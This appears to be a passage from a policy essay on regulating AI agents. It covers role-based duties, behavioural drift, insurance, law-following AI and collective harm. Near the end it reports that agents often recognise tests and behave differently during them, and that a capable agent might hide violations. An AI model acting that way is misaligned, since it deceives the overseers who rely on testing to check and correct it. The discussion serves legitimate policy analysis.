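Singapore's description sorts these three cases best. It works for guidance, but "some degree" of planning is too vague for a law that imposes fines. Interface treats being an agent as a matter of degree that depends on how loosely the user states the goal, how much the system can do, and how well it adapts. This is accurate, but a court eventually has to decide whether a rule applies.

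Lawmakers can often avoid the problem by defining the act instead of the system. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents have much the same internal design, so what matters for regulation is the field an agent works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. A rule about information requests could apply to "any request that no person has read before it is sent". This would also cover some mail merges, which is acceptable if they cause the same burden as requests from AI agents.

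### Developer, deployer or user

The AI Act assigns duties by role. If a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's developer has duties for the model, the software company has duties as the agent's "provider", and the employer that uses the agent has duties as its "deployer". Slaughter and May's *EU clarifies AI transparency duties as deadline looms* points out that a single system can trigger several of these duties at once.

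IMDA concentrates on the organisations that deploy agents. They remain accountable for what the agents do, and should use contracts to settle which duties fall on their suppliers. If the contract leaves gaps, they should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. This works for a bank that can negotiate with its suppliers, but a dentist has to accept whatever terms the supplier offers. Interface notes that deployers often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. Small deployers therefore need rules that give developers duties they cannot pass back by contract.

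A sensible principle is to place each duty on whoever can most easily perform it. Under the cap on information requests, the user should have to give their own name. The service that runs the agent can count requests automatically, so the law could require it to stop at five. The laboratory that trained the model cannot know how many requests a user has already sent, so binding it would achieve nothing. But if agents keep citing court cases that do not exist, a problem the ICO warns about, the laboratory may be able to reduce the errors for everyone.

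The AI Act's strictest duties depend on the field in which an agent works. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an ordinary customer-service agent that issues refunds. An agent that files information requests would probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, because one request harms nobody. IMDA's framework lists "overwhelming external systems with requests" among the dangers of agents, but it is guidance for the organisations that deploy them, and a company that profits from requests has little reason to limit the burden on the office that answers them.

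### Versions and instances

Lawmakers must also decide whether a duty applies to a version of an agent, which may have thousands of running copies, or to each copy. Testing duties should apply mainly to the version, since repeating the same test on every copy would be wasteful. Duties about permissions and records should apply to each copy, because two copies may work for different people with different powers.

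The AI Act roughly ties assessment to the version of a system. A provider of a high-risk system must assess it before putting it on the market, and a "substantial modification" that the original assessment did not foresee generally requires a new one. But an agent can change without an update, because it stores notes, adjusts its plans and may find new ways to use its tools. After six months, the instance that screens one employer's applicants may behave differently from the version that passed the assessment. Nannini and colleagues call this "behavioral drift" and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

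IMDA pays more attention to the instance. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that users be unable to give an agent more powers than they have themselves. It also admits that current identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people or creates other agents.

The two approaches can be combined. The provider of the recruitment agent could test the version and state how much its behaviour may change. The employer could keep a log of each instance and rerun a fixed set of sample applications every month. If an instance's ranking of those samples moved outside the stated range, the employer would have to stop that instance and tell the provider, who could check whether other copies had changed in the same way.

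### When to require insurance

Neither the AI Act nor Singapore's guidance makes insurance compulsory. Interface recommends schemes modelled on Britain's insurance rules for self-driving cars.

The case for compulsory insurance is strongest when an agent can injure strangers and its deployer could not afford to compensate them. Suppose 10,000 small firms each use an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing 200,000 euros of damage to a stranger. A firm with 20,000 euros could pay for a tenth of the damage. The average loss is 200 euros per firm per year, so an insurer could cover each firm for perhaps 260 euros a year, including the insurer's own costs.

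But this assumes the accidents are independent. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model and one fault affects them all on the same day, the damage is 2 billion euros, about 770 times the annual premiums. The insurer would need to spread its customers across different models, or the developer would have to insure against faults common to every copy. Car insurers also have decades of accident statistics, which do not exist for most agents. It would therefore make sense to begin with agents that control physical equipment, where injuries to strangers are likely and fairly easy to price. A clothing shop whose agent overpays refunds loses its own money and can decide whether to insure.

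Insurance doesn't help the information office either. The office has lost staff time rather than suffered an accident, and paying it would not get requesters their answers sooner.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

When an AI agent replaces a person, sometimes no one is left who might refuse an order. Suppose the head of the information office learns that someone has requested an embarrassing report and tells a clerk to delete it. The clerk may refuse or tell a journalist, but an obedient AI agent would delete the report. The law forbids the deletion, but it also relies on the head needing help from people who have consciences and careers of their own.

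O'Keefe and colleagues want to replace this safeguard by designing agents to obey the law. Their "law-following AI" is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. They would require this especially in high-stakes settings such as government, and the agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents without such limits "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

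O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read statutes, reason about them with some reliability and search for recent changes, so no one would have to translate each law into computer code, which lawyers used to think necessary. Future agents could also consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues think the proposal is still needed when developers, deployers and users are liable, because legal immunities often protect governments and officials from lawsuits. The prospect of paying damages may therefore not discourage the head of the office from giving the order.

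More controversially, they want the law to place duties on the agents themselves. An agent would be a "legal actor" that can break the law, without being a legal person that can own property. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with that of Spain's entities without legal personality. The design requirement does not obviously depend on the new status, though. A statute could forbid public bodies to use an agent that has failed a test of whether it refuses illegal orders, and hold a public body responsible if it uses one anyway.

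Statutes can also describe illegal conduct by AI without deciding what the AI intends. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This is close to functional equivalence because it compares only the conduct.

### Harm without lawbreaking

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, supports research on making AI agents comply with the law but doubts that compliance will be enough. Legislators wrote existing laws for humans and human organisations. Billions of agents could obey every one of these laws and still make rapid, small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". Kolt also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI that knows all the world's financial information and laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier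 expects it to find many new loopholes, some too complicated for people ever to notice.

The information office is a small case of the same problem. A law-following agent would refuse to delete the report but would send 50 requests, because the law allows them. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal cannot correct a law that has lost a practical limit, but it could make a corrected law much easier to enforce. Once the legislature adopts a cap, a law-following agent will not invent names to get round it, even if the office has no way to detect false ones. Both ideas are therefore needed, because the benefit of agents obeying the law depends on how good the law is.

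Kolt acknowledges that collective harm is an old problem. Corporations and governments can also do things that no individual can, and the law has dealt with them for centuries, though Kolt calls its record "mixed". This precedent weakens the case for a completely new body of law. The record is still worrying, because lawmakers often took decades to respond to harms caused by large companies, and software spreads much faster than companies grow.

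It may be hard to find out whether agents obey the law. Researchers can test them by giving them opportunities for insider trading or false advertising, and in some cases simply telling an agent to comply improves the result. But agents often recognise a test and behave differently during it, and a very capable agent might hide its violations. Kolt suggests using AI systems to check other AI systems, but concedes that this has its own risks.

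The state's own agents can remove practical limits too. Kolt warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI detects and punishes even the smallest offence. Suppose a town's wardens catch one illegally parked car in 50, and the fine is 40 euros. Each offence then costs the driver 80 cents on average. If cameras and AI agents catch every car, each offence costs 40 euros under the same by-law. Whoever set the fine probably assumed that wardens would miss most cars. Here too, the town can make a neutral correction by lowering the fine for everyone.

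### The case against special rules

Agent-specific rules create two legal regimes for the same act, an outcome UNCITRAL tried to avoid for contracts. People who work with AI will keep moving between the two. Suppose the law bans requests for information from AI agents, and a pensioner dictates a question to an agent, changes two sentences and lets the agent send it. The office must decide who made the request, and if the pensioner appeals, both spend time on a dispute unrelated to the information requested.

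Special rules can also become obsolete. Britain's Freedom of Information Act is more than 25 years old, yet it covers requests made through social media because it does not depend on how a request arrives. By contrast, the January 2026 drafts of a European cybersecurity standard for AI did not reflect two major surveys of attacks on agents, because the surveys appeared after the experts had finished a round of drafting, according to Nannini and colleagues. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An expiry or review date would help by forcing the legislature to check whether agent-specific rules still make sense.

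Companies may also avoid a special rule by relabelling their products. The European Commission notes that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently, so a vendor could plausibly call the same software an "assistant" or a "workflow tool". Defining agents by what they do would prevent this, but would not cover cases where a user presses "send" for the agent.

Small users bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act together with eight other EU laws and set out twelve steps for providers. If following these steps cost 20,000 euros, a provider with a million customers would pay 2 cents per customer, and one with 200 customers would pay 100 euros per customer. Exempting small providers would protect competition, but it would not stop 20 people with one agent each from swamping an office. Placing most of the technical duties on the few companies that develop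 the underlying models would spread the cost more widely, but it would make everyone else more dependent on those companies.

These are good reasons to try a neutral rule first, but neutral rules can also harm people who have never used an AI agent. Suppose ten of the office's 200 requesters are local reporters who have always sent ten requests each by hand. Before agents, their 100 requests and the 190 from everyone else were well within the office's capacity. A cap of five would halve the number of requests the reporters can send, only because other people bought agents. The legislature could exempt journalists, but it would then have to define a journalist, which may be as hard as defining an AI agent. Raising the cap to ten would be simpler. If 20 agent users and the ten reporters each sent ten requests, and the remaining 170 people sent one each, the office would receive 470. It could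 handle the 70 beyond its capacity by hiring about one new person for every six it has now.
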